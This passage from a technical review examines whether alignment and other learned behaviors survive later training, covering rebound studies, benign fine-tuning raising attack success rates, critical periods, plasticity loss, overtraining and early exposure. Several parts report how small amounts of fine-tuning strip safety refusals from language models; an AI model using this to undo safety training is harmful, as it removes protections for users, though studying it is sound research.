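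k is probably the wrong ratio for a particular behavior, because it reflects compute share rather than data share. If one pretraining token in 10,000 belonged to a reply to a harmful request, pretraining would contain 100 million relevant tokens. If all of the billion tokens in the alignment data were relevant, the ratio that matters would be 0.1 rather than 1,000. Even data share can mislead, because some behaviors seem to require a nearly constant number of documents, however large the dataset is.

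### Resistance

The researchers ran two kinds of experiment. The first tests resistance, their term for a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution. They split an SFT dataset into three equal parts and saved a snapshot of the model after training on each part. They then collected each snapshot's responses to held-out prompts and trained the other snapshots on them. Training an earlier snapshot on a later one's responses is forward alignment, and the opposite is inverse alignment.

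The experiment used Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on three datasets: Alpaca (general instructions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and BeaverTails (safe and unsafe answers to harmful questions). Training loss was lower in the inverse direction in all 27 comparisons. For Llama2-7B on Alpaca, it was 0.1589 when snapshot 2 trained on snapshot 1's responses and 0.2018 when snapshot 1 trained on snapshot 2's. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721 in one TruthfulQA comparison, and the paper gives single values with no spread across runs.

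A lower loss does not necessarily mean that the model moved more easily. The loss on another model's responses has two parts:

loss = unpredictability of the responses + mismatch between the two models

If snapshot 1 writes more predictable text than snapshot 2, its responses will produce a lower loss whichever model trains on them. The published figures allow a partial check, because two different snapshots trained on each set of responses. These are the losses for Llama2-7B on Alpaca:

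| Responses from | Snapshot 1 trained on them | Snapshot 2 trained on them | Snapshot 3 trained on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot 1 | – | 0.1589 | 0.1666 |
| Snapshot 2 | 0.2018 | – | 0.1953 |
| Snapshot 3 | 0.2346 | 0.2143 | – |

In the middle row, snapshot 3 moves backward and snapshot 1 moves forward to the same responses. The difference in loss is 0.0065, compared with 0.0429 in the original comparison, so most of the original difference for this model could come from the responses themselves. But with the responses held fixed, the backward loss is still lower in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset (Llama2-13B on Alpaca is the exception), so the predictability of the responses is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

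The snapshots' training histories explain the remaining difference more simply than a pull from pretraining does. Snapshot 3 had trained on all three parts of the data and had passed through snapshot 2's weights on the way, while snapshot 1 had trained on only one part. The experiment also did not measure how easily a model returns to its pretrained behavior, because every target came from a model partway through SFT and none came from the base model.

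### Rebound

The other experiment tests rebound, a fine-tuned model's tendency to return quickly toward the pretrained distribution when further training pushes it that way. The researchers trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive examples and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. In one task, the examples were favorable and unfavorable film reviews from IMDb, and a classifier measured the share of generated reviews that were favorable. In the other, they were safe and unsafe answers from BeaverTails, and a separate model scored the generated answers for safety.

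Models with more positive training started with higher scores, but a small number of negative examples lowered their scores faster, eventually to below those of models with less positive training. In every case, the scores fell quickly and then leveled off. *Language Models Resist Alignment* attributes the fast fall to rebound and the leveling off to resistance once the model is close to its pretrained distribution.

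The pattern also appeared on film reviews when the second stage used DPO, when the model was Qwen1.5 72B, and when negative training came before positive training. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones fell faster at first and more slowly later. So did checkpoints with more pretraining from TinyLlama, a small open model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. One test compared checkpoints at 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens, and another compared checkpoints at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion.

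The shape of the curves is weak evidence for elasticity. The old output in the two-weight model also fell fast and then slowly, without a large dataset, because updates shrink with the error on the new data. The negative examples also train directly against the positive behavior, so a model that becomes more negative may be learning from them. To show a return to pretraining, the second stage would need data that favors neither positive nor negative behavior.

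The effect of extra positive data is hard to reconcile with the volume account. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples makes k ten times smaller, which according to the theorem should make the positive behavior more stable relative to pretraining, but it became less stable. The researchers attribute this to the model having moved further from its pretrained distribution, which gives it further to return. That could explain a faster fall, but a pull toward a common resting point would bring all the models to the same level, not leave the most heavily trained ones lowest.

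The comparison of model sizes has a different problem. Larger models often learn new data in fewer steps, so they may have fallen faster because they learned the negative examples faster. The researchers did not compare the models at points where they had learned the negative examples equally well.

The TinyLlama result is the closest to a direct test of volume, since the model and the fine-tuning data stay the same while the amount of pretraining varies. But overtraining could also explain it, since very long pretraining may make weights more sensitive to any later change. The paper also reports only the order of the curves. Pretraining data grew by half from the first checkpoint to the last in the main comparison and tenfold in the other, so the researchers could have checked the theorem's numerical prediction. They acknowledge that cost kept them from testing elasticity systematically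 throughout pretraining and alignment.

### An account of rebound without dataset size

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reproduced the rebound and proposed a different mechanism. They define a model's alignment score S as the probability that it gives an aligned response, and derive how one step of SFT changes S. The change has two parts. The driving force depends on whether the new training data look more like the model's aligned responses or its non-aligned ones. The rebound force depends only on the model's current outputs. In the simplest case, with responses of one token and no similarity between tokens, it is proportional to

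−S × C₊ + (1 − S) × C₋

C₊ measures how concentrated the aligned responses are. It is the sum of their squared probabilities, given that the response is aligned, and C₋ is the same measure for non-aligned responses. Suppose S is 0.9 and the non-aligned responses are spread evenly over ten options, so that C₋ is 0.1. If the model always refuses the same way, C₊ is 1 and the rebound force is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If it has ten equally likely ways to refuse, C₊ is 0.1 and the force is −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08. The expression has no term for the size of an earlier dataset, so earlier training matters only through its effect on the current model.

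Huang and colleagues tested this on base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, after briefly training them on Alpaca to follow instructions. They trained the Llama and Gemma models on safe answers and then on unsafe ones, sampling 8,192 examples for each stage. The safety rate fell rapidly back to its starting level, however long the first stage had lasted. The study therefore replicated the rebound, but not a noticeable dependence on the amount of alignment training. It gives no more support than the original to the idea that more data makes a behavior last longer.

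Models that the researchers had first trained on harmful or incorrect advice also rebounded, losing most of the resulting misbehavior after a few steps of training on good advice. This fits a return to pretraining, but also the recency account, since the later training data again opposed the earlier data.

To test the role of concentration, the researchers built four sets of safe answers to the same harmful prompts: one fixed refusal, ten stock refusals, ordinary safe answers written by Qwen3-8B, and those answers rewritten in ten styles, such as poetic or technical. Models trained on the narrower sets lost safety faster, even when compared at the same safety rate. This happened with both unsafe fine-tuning and fine-tuning on Alpaca, which is unrelated to safety. The Alpaca result is better evidence of rebound than a test with opposing data, but the models had already trained on Alpaca during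 the warm-up, so this stage partly repeated earlier training.

The four sets also differ in volume. A stock refusal is about ten words long, while a full safe answer can run to several sentences, so the models trained on varied answers probably had more safety tokens as well. Fixing the number of tokens would separate the effect of variety from that of volume. The theory covers only SFT on limited data, and it assumes that training on one example affects others in roughly the same way throughout training. Huang and colleagues do not apply it to pretraining, so it offers another way to explain rebound but does not rule out an effect of pretraining volume.

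More alignment training did have a lasting effect. After the second stage had returned the models to their starting scores, Huang and colleagues trained them again on the original data. Models with a longer first stage relearned the behavior faster, which is the kind of saving Ebbinghaus measured. The log-probabilities also still showed traces of the earlier training. In one run with Gemma-2-2B, the average log-probability per token of the original safe answers was −1.376 in the base model. At the matched checkpoints, it was −1.152 after 128 steps of first-stage training and −1.041 after 1,024 steps.

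A pull toward pretraining cannot by itself explain why models with the same safety score differ in this way. In this case, training volume seems to affect what remains hidden in the weights, even though it did not preserve the visible behavior. The second stage, which used the same prompts, could account for part of the gap between the base model and the 128-step model, but it doesn't explain the further rise between 128 and 1,024 steps.

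### Benign data and the direction of drift

If elasticity is a general property, benign fine-tuning should also move a model toward its pretrained distribution. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for this drift. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a collection of 15,000 harmless instructions and answers. They selected either the examples with the largest gradients, those with gradients near the median, or a random sample.

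Training on large-gradient examples raised Qwen's attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that succeed) the most, from 2.1% to 18.4%. The rate reached 12.7% with random examples and 5.8% with median-gradient ones. The model trained on large-gradient examples was also the closest to the pretrained distribution, with a KL divergence of 0.14, compared with 0.15 for random and 0.18 for median-gradient examples, and the farthest from the aligned distribution. The ordering was the same in LLaMA.

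Bach and colleagues interpret this as evidence for elastic reversion. However, the differences in divergence from the pretrained distribution are small in Qwen, and without the original aligned model's divergence, we can't tell how far any of the models moved toward pretraining. The researchers also compared the gradients with the direction in weight space from the aligned model back to the pretrained one. In the final layer, larger gradients pointed somewhat more in that direction, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41, but the middle layers showed no such relationship.

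Many of the large-gradient examples were short-answer tasks, with target answers much terser than the aligned model's usual replies. Learning to answer tersely could weaken refusals without any general pull from pretraining. The experiment also shows that the amount of data alone doesn't determine its effect. All three groups contained the same number of examples and followed the same earlier training, but the attack success rate in Qwen was about three times as high after the large-gradient examples as after the median-gradient ones.

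### When volume does govern behavior

The theorem's assumption that a model fits all its data together holds if training keeps drawing on the whole history. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, simulated learners with and without this full replay. Each learner repeatedly meets situations in which it can either complete a task or follow a rule of conduct. In the human environment, 60 of the 144 situations never reward completing the task, whereas every situation in the other environment, a sandbox, does.

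Their simplest learner counts outcomes separately for each situation. In a situation where humans never reward the task, its probability of breaking the rule is

(1 + n) ÷ (2 + h + n)

where h is the number of exposures in the human environment and n the number in the sandbox. The 1 and the 2 give it a probability of one half before it has any experience. Only the totals matter to this learner, so it follows the volume account exactly. It takes about as many sandbox exposures to make it break the rule half the time as it had human exposures. A learner with limited memory, which moves 10% of the way toward the latest outcome each time, reaches that point after at most 7 sandbox exposures, however long its earlier training was.

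Brennan and colleagues then trained small neural networks to predict which action the environment would reward. With full replay, each batch was a random sample from the network's entire history. Without replay, each batch contained only copies of the newest observation. Both conditions used the same number of updates per observation.

After about 139 human exposures and 21 sandbox exposures per situation, the network with full replay broke the rule with a probability of 0.123, close to the counting formula's prediction of 0.135. Without replay, the probability had already reached 0.999 after 3.5 sandbox exposures. The researchers also varied the length of the human phase and recorded how many sandbox exposures it took for the average probability of breaking the rule to reach one half:

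| Human exposures first | Counting formula | Full replay | No replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| 139 | 139 | 129 | 1 |
| 1,389 | 1,389 | 1,197 | 1 |

Reversing the order of the environments produced the same pattern in the opposite direction. After 14 sandbox exposures and then 139 human ones, the network with full replay still broke the rule with a probability of about 0.1, in line with the formula. The network without replay fell below 0.1 within about 30 observations in total, before most of the 144 situations had come up again. The earlier exposures had a lasting effect only when replay kept them in the training data, and the size of that effect depended on their share of the total.

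Partial replay gave results between those of full replay and no replay. The researchers summarized how fast each network changed in the sandbox by fitting the limited-memory learner to its behavior. The fitted timescale was 154 exposures with full replay, 135 when the network drew on its latest 20,000 observations, 8 with its latest 2,000, and about 1 without replay.

Even under full replay, more earlier training protects much less against occasional lapses than against a complete reversal. With one decision checked per exposure, the median time to the first violation was 6 sandbox exposures after the shortest human phase and 48 after the longest. A hundredfold increase in earlier training delayed the first lapse only eightfold, because even a small chance of breaking the rule on each decision makes a violation likely over many decisions.

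The effect of data volume also depended on the training objective. Some networks learned by reinforcement to repeat their own actions that had earned a reward. With full replay, these networks almost never broke the rule, even after the sandbox phase. Such a learner tends toward the action that is rewarded more often, so contrary examples may have no visible effect until they are the majority.

These networks have two hidden layers of 32 units and output a single probability. Brennan and colleagues leave testing language models to future work. Ordinary fine-tuning resembles the condition without replay because its batches contain only new data, though each batch has many different examples rather than copies of one. Full replay would be impractical for a language model because, after a trillion tokens of pretraining, a billion tokens of new data would make up only about 0.1% of each batch.

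## Does the earliest training leave marks that later training cannot remove?

Early training could have lasting effects without replay if it changed what a network can learn afterward. The classic evidence for this version of the primacy account dates from 2000 to 2024 and comes from small models of word learning, image classifiers and simulated robots. Most of it shows that early training can harm later learning, not that early behaviors survive. Research on language models since 2025 shows that very long pretraining can instead make everything a model has learned easier to damage.

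### Critical periods in image networks

Kittens deprived of sight in one eye during an early stretch of life, called a critical period, never fully recover normal vision. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for the same effect in networks that sort small photographs into categories. They trained each network on blurred images for a varying number of epochs (passes through the dataset), then on sharp images for another 160 epochs, so every network got the same amount of sharp data.

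When the training images stayed blurred beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp images. A 40-epoch blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or none when it began much later. The amount of blurred data was the same in both cases, so the volume account cannot explain the difference.

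The kind of early data also mattered. Random noise did less harm than blur, probably because a network learns nothing about images from noise but learns from blur that fine detail is absent. Networks first trained on upside-down images or shuffled category labels recovered quickly. The lasting damage was greater in deeper networks, and it also appeared at a constant learning rate, so a falling rate was not the cause. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) later reproduced critical periods in networks simple enough to analyze mathematically, and traced them mainly to depth and the structure of the data.

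The lasting effect in these experiments is poor performance on the later data. They do not show that a skill learned from blurred images survives training on sharp ones. The quick recovery from shuffled labels is also a reason for caution in applying the results to language models. Safety training mostly changes how a model responds to requests it can already interpret, which seems closer to changing labels than to blurring images.

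A direct test in language models found that early learning was not protected. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) trained models on German or Finnish and then on English, for 48 epochs each. The models still lost much of their first language, and the longer first phase did not entrench it. Each condition was run only once, but the result agrees with the recency account.

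### Primacy bias and loss of plasticity

Reinforcement learning agents can also suffer from too much early training. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. The agent stored its experience in a replay buffer and trained on samples from it, normally making one update per step of experience. In the test condition, it paused after 100 steps and made 100,000 updates on the data from those steps before resuming normal training. It had still not recovered after almost a million further steps, when the early burst made up only about a tenth of all its updates.

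The agent's data were good enough to learn from. The researchers trained another agent with nine updates per step, and it performed poorly. When they gave its replay buffer to a freshly initialized network, the new network learned quickly.

Periodically resetting some or all of the network's weights while keeping the buffer also helped. For the algorithm used in the robot experiment, these resets raised the average of the middle half of scores on a set of simulated control tasks from 501 to 656. Emptying the buffer as well badly hurt performance.

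Primacy bias reflects both the order of the data and their share of the training, because an experience that enters the buffer early is available for more updates than one that enters late. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that researchers have moved away from early overfitting as the explanation. They now look for measurable changes in the network, such as units that stop responding, weights that keep growing, and internal representations that become less varied.

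Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that a network's ability to learn can decline over a long sequence of tasks, even without a burst of early training. They trained image networks on thousands of tasks in turn, each of which was to tell two kinds of image apart, such as cats and houses. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear network, or worse, even though the tasks had not become harder.

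In another experiment, the researchers added image categories five at a time and kept training on the old ones, so forgetting could not explain a drop in accuracy. Once the network had been trained on all 100 categories, its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained on all of them from scratch. Penalizing large weights reduced the loss of plasticity in many cases. Continual backpropagation, which keeps reinitializing a small fraction of little-used units, eliminated the loss in this experiment.

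Dohare and colleagues distinguish loss of plasticity, where a network becomes worse at learning new tasks, from catastrophic forgetting, where it loses old ones. A network can have both problems, so reduced plasticity is not evidence that early behaviors last. They did not test large language models because a systematic study would have cost too much. Such models clearly remain plastic enough for a little fine-tuning to change them a great deal. For example, fine-tuning Llama-2 on ten conversations reversed its refusals.

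### Words learned early

Word learning is a more direct example of early learning that lasts. People recognize and produce words faster if they learned them early in life. But early words also tend to be common, so the effect of order is hard to separate from that of total exposure. In *Age of acquisition effects in adult lexical processing reflect loss of plasticity*, Ellis and Lambon Ralph (2000) used simulated networks to vary order and exposure separately.

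The network had 100 input units, 50 hidden units and 100 output units, and learned to turn one pattern of active units into another. Some patterns were in the training data from the start. The researchers added others later, while training on the early ones continued. Mermillod, Bonin and colleagues (2012), in *Computational Evidence That Frequency Trajectory Theory Does Not Oppose But Emerges*, summarize the main results:

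| Training condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Late patterns appear more often, so that total exposure is equal by the end | The network still performs better on early patterns |
| Early patterns appear a tenth as often once learned | No harm to early patterns |
| Early patterns disappear from training | Some forgetting |
| Patterns enter very late | The network learns them well only if they appear very often |

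The first result is the clearest support for primacy in this literature because total exposure was equal. More frequent training also helped regardless of order, so the simulations partly support the volume account.

Early items keep their advantage only if training on them continues, although a small amount is enough. *Age of acquisition effects depend on the mapping between representations* (Lambon Ralph and Ehsan, 2006) explains that this advantage is compatible with the catastrophic interference McCloskey and Cohen described, because continued training on the early items acts as replay. Language acquisition usually includes replay, since adults keep hearing the words they learned as children, but a narrow behavior trained in one phase of a language model's training may never appear in later phases.

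One proposed cause of the early advantage is specific to the units in these networks. Their outputs lie between 0 and 1, and the size of a weight change is proportional to

error × y × (1 − y)

where y is the unit's output. The product y × (1 − y) is 0.25 when y is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when y is 0.99. Early training pushes outputs toward 0 or 1, so the same error then causes a weight change about 25 times smaller. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, added 0.1 to the product to keep it away from zero, and the early advantage disappeared. Without the addition, the advantage returned, and early patterns also suffered much less forgetting when later patterns were trained alone. Ellis and Lambon Ralph had still found an early advantage with this kind of change, possibly because their training sets differed.

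The standard next-token loss cancels this factor at the output of a language model, but an early advantage could still arise. In some of their simulations for *The Early Word Catches the Weights*, Smith, Cottrell and Anderson used a loss with the same property and still found that patterns learned earlier ended with lower error. However, they trained on all patterns from the start and recorded when the network learned each one. Patterns that resembled the rest of the data tended to be learned first, so ease of learning could explain both why they were learned early and why their final error was low.

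The advantage also depends on whether early lessons help with later ones. *Age of Acquisition Effects in Word Reading and Other Tasks* (Zevin and Seidenberg, 2002) found no lasting early advantage in a network that learned to pronounce a large set of English words. Learning "cat" and "dog" makes "cot" easy, so late words need little new learning. An advantage appeared when early and late words had little in common. Lambon Ralph and Ehsan likewise found that the disadvantage of entering late was largest when the link between input and output was arbitrary, as it is between an object and its name. If this carries over to language models, order should matter more for isolated facts than for grammar or general habits.

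### Curriculum learning

Curriculum learning presents training examples in a planned order, often from easy to hard. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues popularized the idea in *Curriculum Learning* (2009), which reported benefits in image and language tasks. In *When Do Curricula Work?* (2021), Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur compared easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and random orders on standard image datasets and found little difference under ordinary conditions, but easy-to-hard order helped when training time was short or the labels were noisy.

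Results for language model pretraining are also mixed. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) ordered examples by their estimated influence on the model. This order beat random order by up to 12.42 percentage points for one type of model and 4.62 for another. The experiments used little data, and the paper suggests the gains may come from training dynamics rather than from any resemblance to how children learn.

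A curriculum can also help by leaving out bad data. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) tested this with three curriculum runs that had performed best before reaching the hardest examples. Training in random order on only the examples used up to that point beat training in random order on the full dataset, so part of the gain came from selection. Training on those same examples in the curriculum's order did better than either.

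*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three curricula on a fixed sample of text, including one based on the age at which people learn words. Training went through the same broad phases in every case, and the curricula mainly changed which data the model trained on within each phase.

Developers often save their best data for the end of pretraining, when the learning rate is usually lowest. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) identify this conflict in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*. In a small experiment on it, described in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers raised the proportion of curated data over the final 10% of training under two learning-rate schedules. One was a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually through the run. The other was a warmup-stable-decay (WSD)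 schedule, which holds the rate constant and then lowers it quickly, in this case over the same final 10%.

Curated data gave the best score of the four runs, 38.10, with the WSD schedule, but slightly lowered the score with the cosine schedule. Both schedules lowered the learning rate from a peak of 0.001 to 0.0001. Over the final tenth of the run, the cosine rate would average about 0.00011, while the WSD rate would average about 0.00055 if it fell in a straight line. The same curated tokens, with the same compute, could therefore move the weights about five times as far under WSD. The developers suggest that the cosine learning rate was too low for the model to adapt to the new mixture, but they have not yet tested this.

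These experiments compare models at the end of pretraining, so they measure an effect on final performance rather than on durability. A curriculum could produce a better base model that loses more in later fine-tuning, and data placed last may seem more effective just because no later training has weakened its effect.

### Catastrophic overtraining

Pretraining a model on more data usually makes it a better base model, but Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that it can make the fine-tuned model worse. They call this catastrophic overtraining.

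"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" compares fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining, using the learning rate that worked best for each. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After instruction tuning on the Anthropic-HH dataset, it scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it performed about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

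The effect did not appear in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models tested up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may be less prone to it, or these may not have trained long enough for their size. OLMo-1B began to decline at around 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter, while 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter for the larger models.

Public checkpoints from a single run also differ in learning rate, which falls as training continues. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of each run. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate each did more damage to models with more pretraining. They call this progressive sensitivity.

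At first, the base model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so more pretraining helps the fine-tuned model. Past some point, sensitivity grows faster, and more pretraining hurts the fine-tuned model. A lower fine-tuning learning rate can delay that point, but it may also keep the model from learning the new task well. Even when the researchers tuned the rate for the new task, long pretraining eventually worsened the retained pretraining performance on four of the datasets they tried, including mathematics and code.

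A simple linear model shows how learning more can leave a network worse off. In the theory that Springer and colleagues develop, pretraining learns features one after another, from strongest to weakest. Let p be the strength that pretraining gives a feature and f the strength that the fine-tuning task calls for. The feature's contribution to the pretraining loss is then

- p² if pretraining never reached the feature, because fine-tuning leaves it at zero
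- (f − p)² if pretraining learned the feature and fine-tuning then changed it

If p is 1 and f is 3, the contribution is 1 for the unlearned feature and 4 for the learned one. Longer pretraining gives fine-tuning more features to distort, and the extra pretraining does net harm whenever f is more than twice p. Real language models are not linear, so this explains how overtraining could happen but does not predict when it will.

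### Sharpness and forgetting

Loss curvature, or sharpness, gives a more general account of this sensitivity. After long pretraining, a small change to the weights raises the pretraining loss by approximately

½ × (distance moved)² × (curvature in that direction)

Fine-tuning can move a model's weights a long way with little forgetting if they start on a flat part of the loss surface, but the same movement causes more forgetting on a sharp part. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ending pretraining on a flatter part of the surface reduces forgetting. The study included more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning experiments, mainly on models with 20 to 150 million parameters, pretrained on 4 to 192 billion tokens.

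Their main method was sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favors weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much, but it roughly doubles the compute per step. In a 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 after ordinary pretraining and by 0.1 after SAM, at the same fine-tuning loss. SAM also reduced forgetting when the base models had equal pretraining losses, so its benefit was not just an early stopping effect. Its advantage grew with the amount of pretraining.

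Changing the learning rate also helped, without additional compute. A higher peak rate reduced forgetting even when it made the base model worse. With a WSD schedule and 192 billion tokens, lowering the rate over the last 20% of the run produced the best base model, but lowering it over only the last 5%, the shortest period tested, gave the best trade-off between learning code and retaining pretraining performance. These runs used the same amount of data and compute, so neither can explain the difference in durability.

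Rofin and colleagues also found that lowering the learning rate increases sharpness and worsens forgetting during SFT. Springer and colleagues' controlled runs all ended at a learning rate of zero, but on a cosine schedule a longer run also spends more steps at low rates. Some of the added fragility in the longer runs may therefore come from those steps rather than from the amount of text.

Watts and colleagues tested a larger model, OLMo-2-1B. They took it after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and midtrained it on 50 billion more, using either SAM or the standard optimizer. Before post-training, the SAM model scored slightly worse on a set of benchmarks (42.9 against 43.2). But it lost 31% less performance than the standard model after training on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another, and 35% less after instruction tuning. According to the paper's conclusion, SAM gave no improvement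 after training on music data, but another passage reports a benefit on all four datasets. Midtraining used about 1.2% of the tokens, or 2.4% of the compute if SAM doubled the compute per token, yet it affected how well the results of pretraining survived later training.

Curvature only roughly predicts how much a model forgets. The formula usually overestimated the damage from fine-tuning, and the gap widened with longer pretraining. Sensitivity also does not necessarily rise in every network. In the image classifiers of Achille and colleagues, a related measure rose early in training and then fell, although those networks made many passes over a small dataset. Watts and colleagues studied SFT and reducing the precision of the weights, but not preference optimization or reinforcement learning.

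Overtraining is a problem for the volume account. With about 30% more pretraining, OLMo-1B performed worse after the same kind of fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues had also found that longer pretraining increased forgetting in a small model of fixed size. More data can still raise the score that remains after fine-tuning, as long as the base model improves faster than it becomes fragile. In that range, the final score and the drop during fine-tuning both rise, so whether a study appears to support the volume account can depend on which of the two it reports.

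Additional pretraining made models' abilities easier to damage, which is hard to reconcile with a simple primacy account in which early training fixes those abilities in place. The SAM and learning-rate results instead suggest that how pretraining ends strongly affects the durability of what the model learned earlier. These results concern average loss and broad benchmarks, so a fragile model could still have individual behaviors that last much longer than others.

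## With the amount of data held fixed, does seeing it earlier make it last longer?

Feng and colleagues separate the effect of pretraining coming first from that of its size. They take a small dataset that a developer would normally save for post-training, mix part of it into pretraining, which they call early exposure, and check how much of the resulting skill survives later fine-tuning. The early data adds to the total in one experiment, while in the other the total stays fixed and only the split between the two phases changes.

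### The three stages

Each model is pretrained on C4, a large collection of web text, then post-trained on a target dataset and finally fine-tuned on an unrelated one. The main models have 135 million parameters and are pretrained on about 10 billion tokens. In the two controlled experiments, the target dataset is 30, 150 or 300 million tokens from MusicPile, a collection of text about music, and fine-tuning uses 200 million tokens of chemistry text at a fixed learning rate.

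The later stages are all small compared with pretraining. The music sets range from 0.3% to about 3% of the size of the pretraining text, and the chemistry text is 2%.

The fraction of the music set that goes into pretraining, λ, is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The music text is mixed in with the web text, so "early" means during pretraining in general, not just at its start.

### A benefit that appears only after later training

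In the experiment that adds exposure, every model post-trains on the full music set, regardless of what it was pretrained on. Post-training repeats the set until the loss on held-out music text stops improving, up to 2 billion tokens. That limit allows more than 60 passes through the smallest set and almost seven through the largest, compared with at most one pass during pretraining.

Early exposure made almost no difference to the immediate loss, the music loss just after post-training. But with all three sizes of music set, the retained loss, measured after the chemistry training, fell steadily as λ rose. Feng and colleagues also compared matched pairs of models across many training settings, this time with instruction data as the last stage. In most pairs, the two models had nearly the same music loss before that stage, but afterwards the one with early exposure often had a much lower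 music loss.

A developer who tested these models only at release would have seen no reason to prefer the ones with early exposure. But the experiment can't show that timing made the skill last longer, because those models also trained on more music text in total. As with model A in the hypothetical refusal example, part of the skill was there before post-training, so post-training had less to add, and later training had less of that addition to undo.

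### A fixed budget

The other experiment removes the extra exposure by training each model on the music set exactly once, with a fraction λ in pretraining and the rest in post-training. For the 300-million-token set, the split is as follows, with shares calculated over all tokens before the chemistry stage.

| λ | Music tokens in pretraining | Music tokens in post-training | Post-training's compute share | Music's data share |
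|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 million | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 0.25 | 75 million | 225 million | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 150 million | 150 million | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| 0.75 | 225 million | 75 million | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 300 million | 0 | 0% | 2.9% |

As λ increased, the immediate loss rose and the retained loss fell, again for all three model sizes. The models trained on music text only in post-training were the best at music before the chemistry training and the worst after it.

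This crossover is stronger evidence than a smaller drop alone. A model that has learned less music also has less to forget, so a small drop could just reflect a poor start. Here the models that started behind finished ahead, so early exposure both reduced the erosion and improved final performance.

Something about how the models learned the early music text must also have made it more durable, because its age alone can't explain the crossover. On the logarithmic forgetting curve that Chang and colleagues measured, older material has already been through its steepest decline, so it should lose little during a short chemistry phase, but it never overtakes newer material that began with the same gain.

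Timing is only one possible explanation, because moving the text also changes other things. In pretraining, the music text is mixed with web text, while in post-training the model trains on music alone. Mixing could lead training to weights that suit both kinds of text, as mixing the old example back in did for the two-weight model. The learning rate also differs between the phases, and a higher λ means a shorter post-training phase, which moves the weights less. A run with all the music text in one block at the start of pretraining would help separate the effect of timing from that of mixing, but the study does not include one.

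### Which measure is best in the middle?

According to the study's text and the figure's caption, retained loss keeps improving as λ increases. If this holds over the whole range, retention is best at λ = 1, with all the music text in pretraining. The text specifies only that retention is best at a positive λ, which could be 1. According to the abstract, "the optimum lies at neither extreme" when the budget is fixed, but this is not a claim that retention is best with an intermediate split.

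| Measure | Best split |
|---|---|
| Immediate music loss | λ = 0, everything in post-training |
| Retained music loss | A positive λ, and λ = 1 if the described trend continues to the end |
| Both together | Depends on how much weight each one gets |

The claim that a middle split is best makes sense for a developer who cares about both losses, but only if the loss curves bend. If both losses changed linearly with the split, any weighted average of them would be lowest at one end or the other. Feng and colleagues do not define a combined score, so their result does not identify a particular split as best.

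*Resistance to Forgetting*, Feng's earlier account of the project, describes the same fixed-budget design, but with more C4 web text instead of chemistry as the last stage. Music performance right after post-training was typically best at λ = 0.5. Putting the whole budget in pretraining gave worse initial performance but strong resistance to forgetting. The two accounts agree about retention but disagree about which split is best before any forgetting.

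Kotha and Liang also split a fixed set of target data between an earlier and a later stage, and measured performance immediately after training. With all the target data in the later stage, a model trained without replay would have needed 1.85 times as much mathematics data, 2.06 times as much instruction data or 1.53 times as much code to match one trained with the best amount of replay. Allowing some of the target data to move to the earlier stage raised these figures to 2.49 for mathematics and 4.80 for instruction data, but left code at 1.53.

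Whether early exposure helps immediate performance seems to depend on the data and the training recipe. For example, Kotha and Liang used a single learning-rate schedule across both stages and allowed repeated passes through the target data, while the fixed-budget music experiment allowed only one pass. Kotha and Liang's experiments had no third stage, so they don't show how long the skill would last.

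### Features that later training leaves alone

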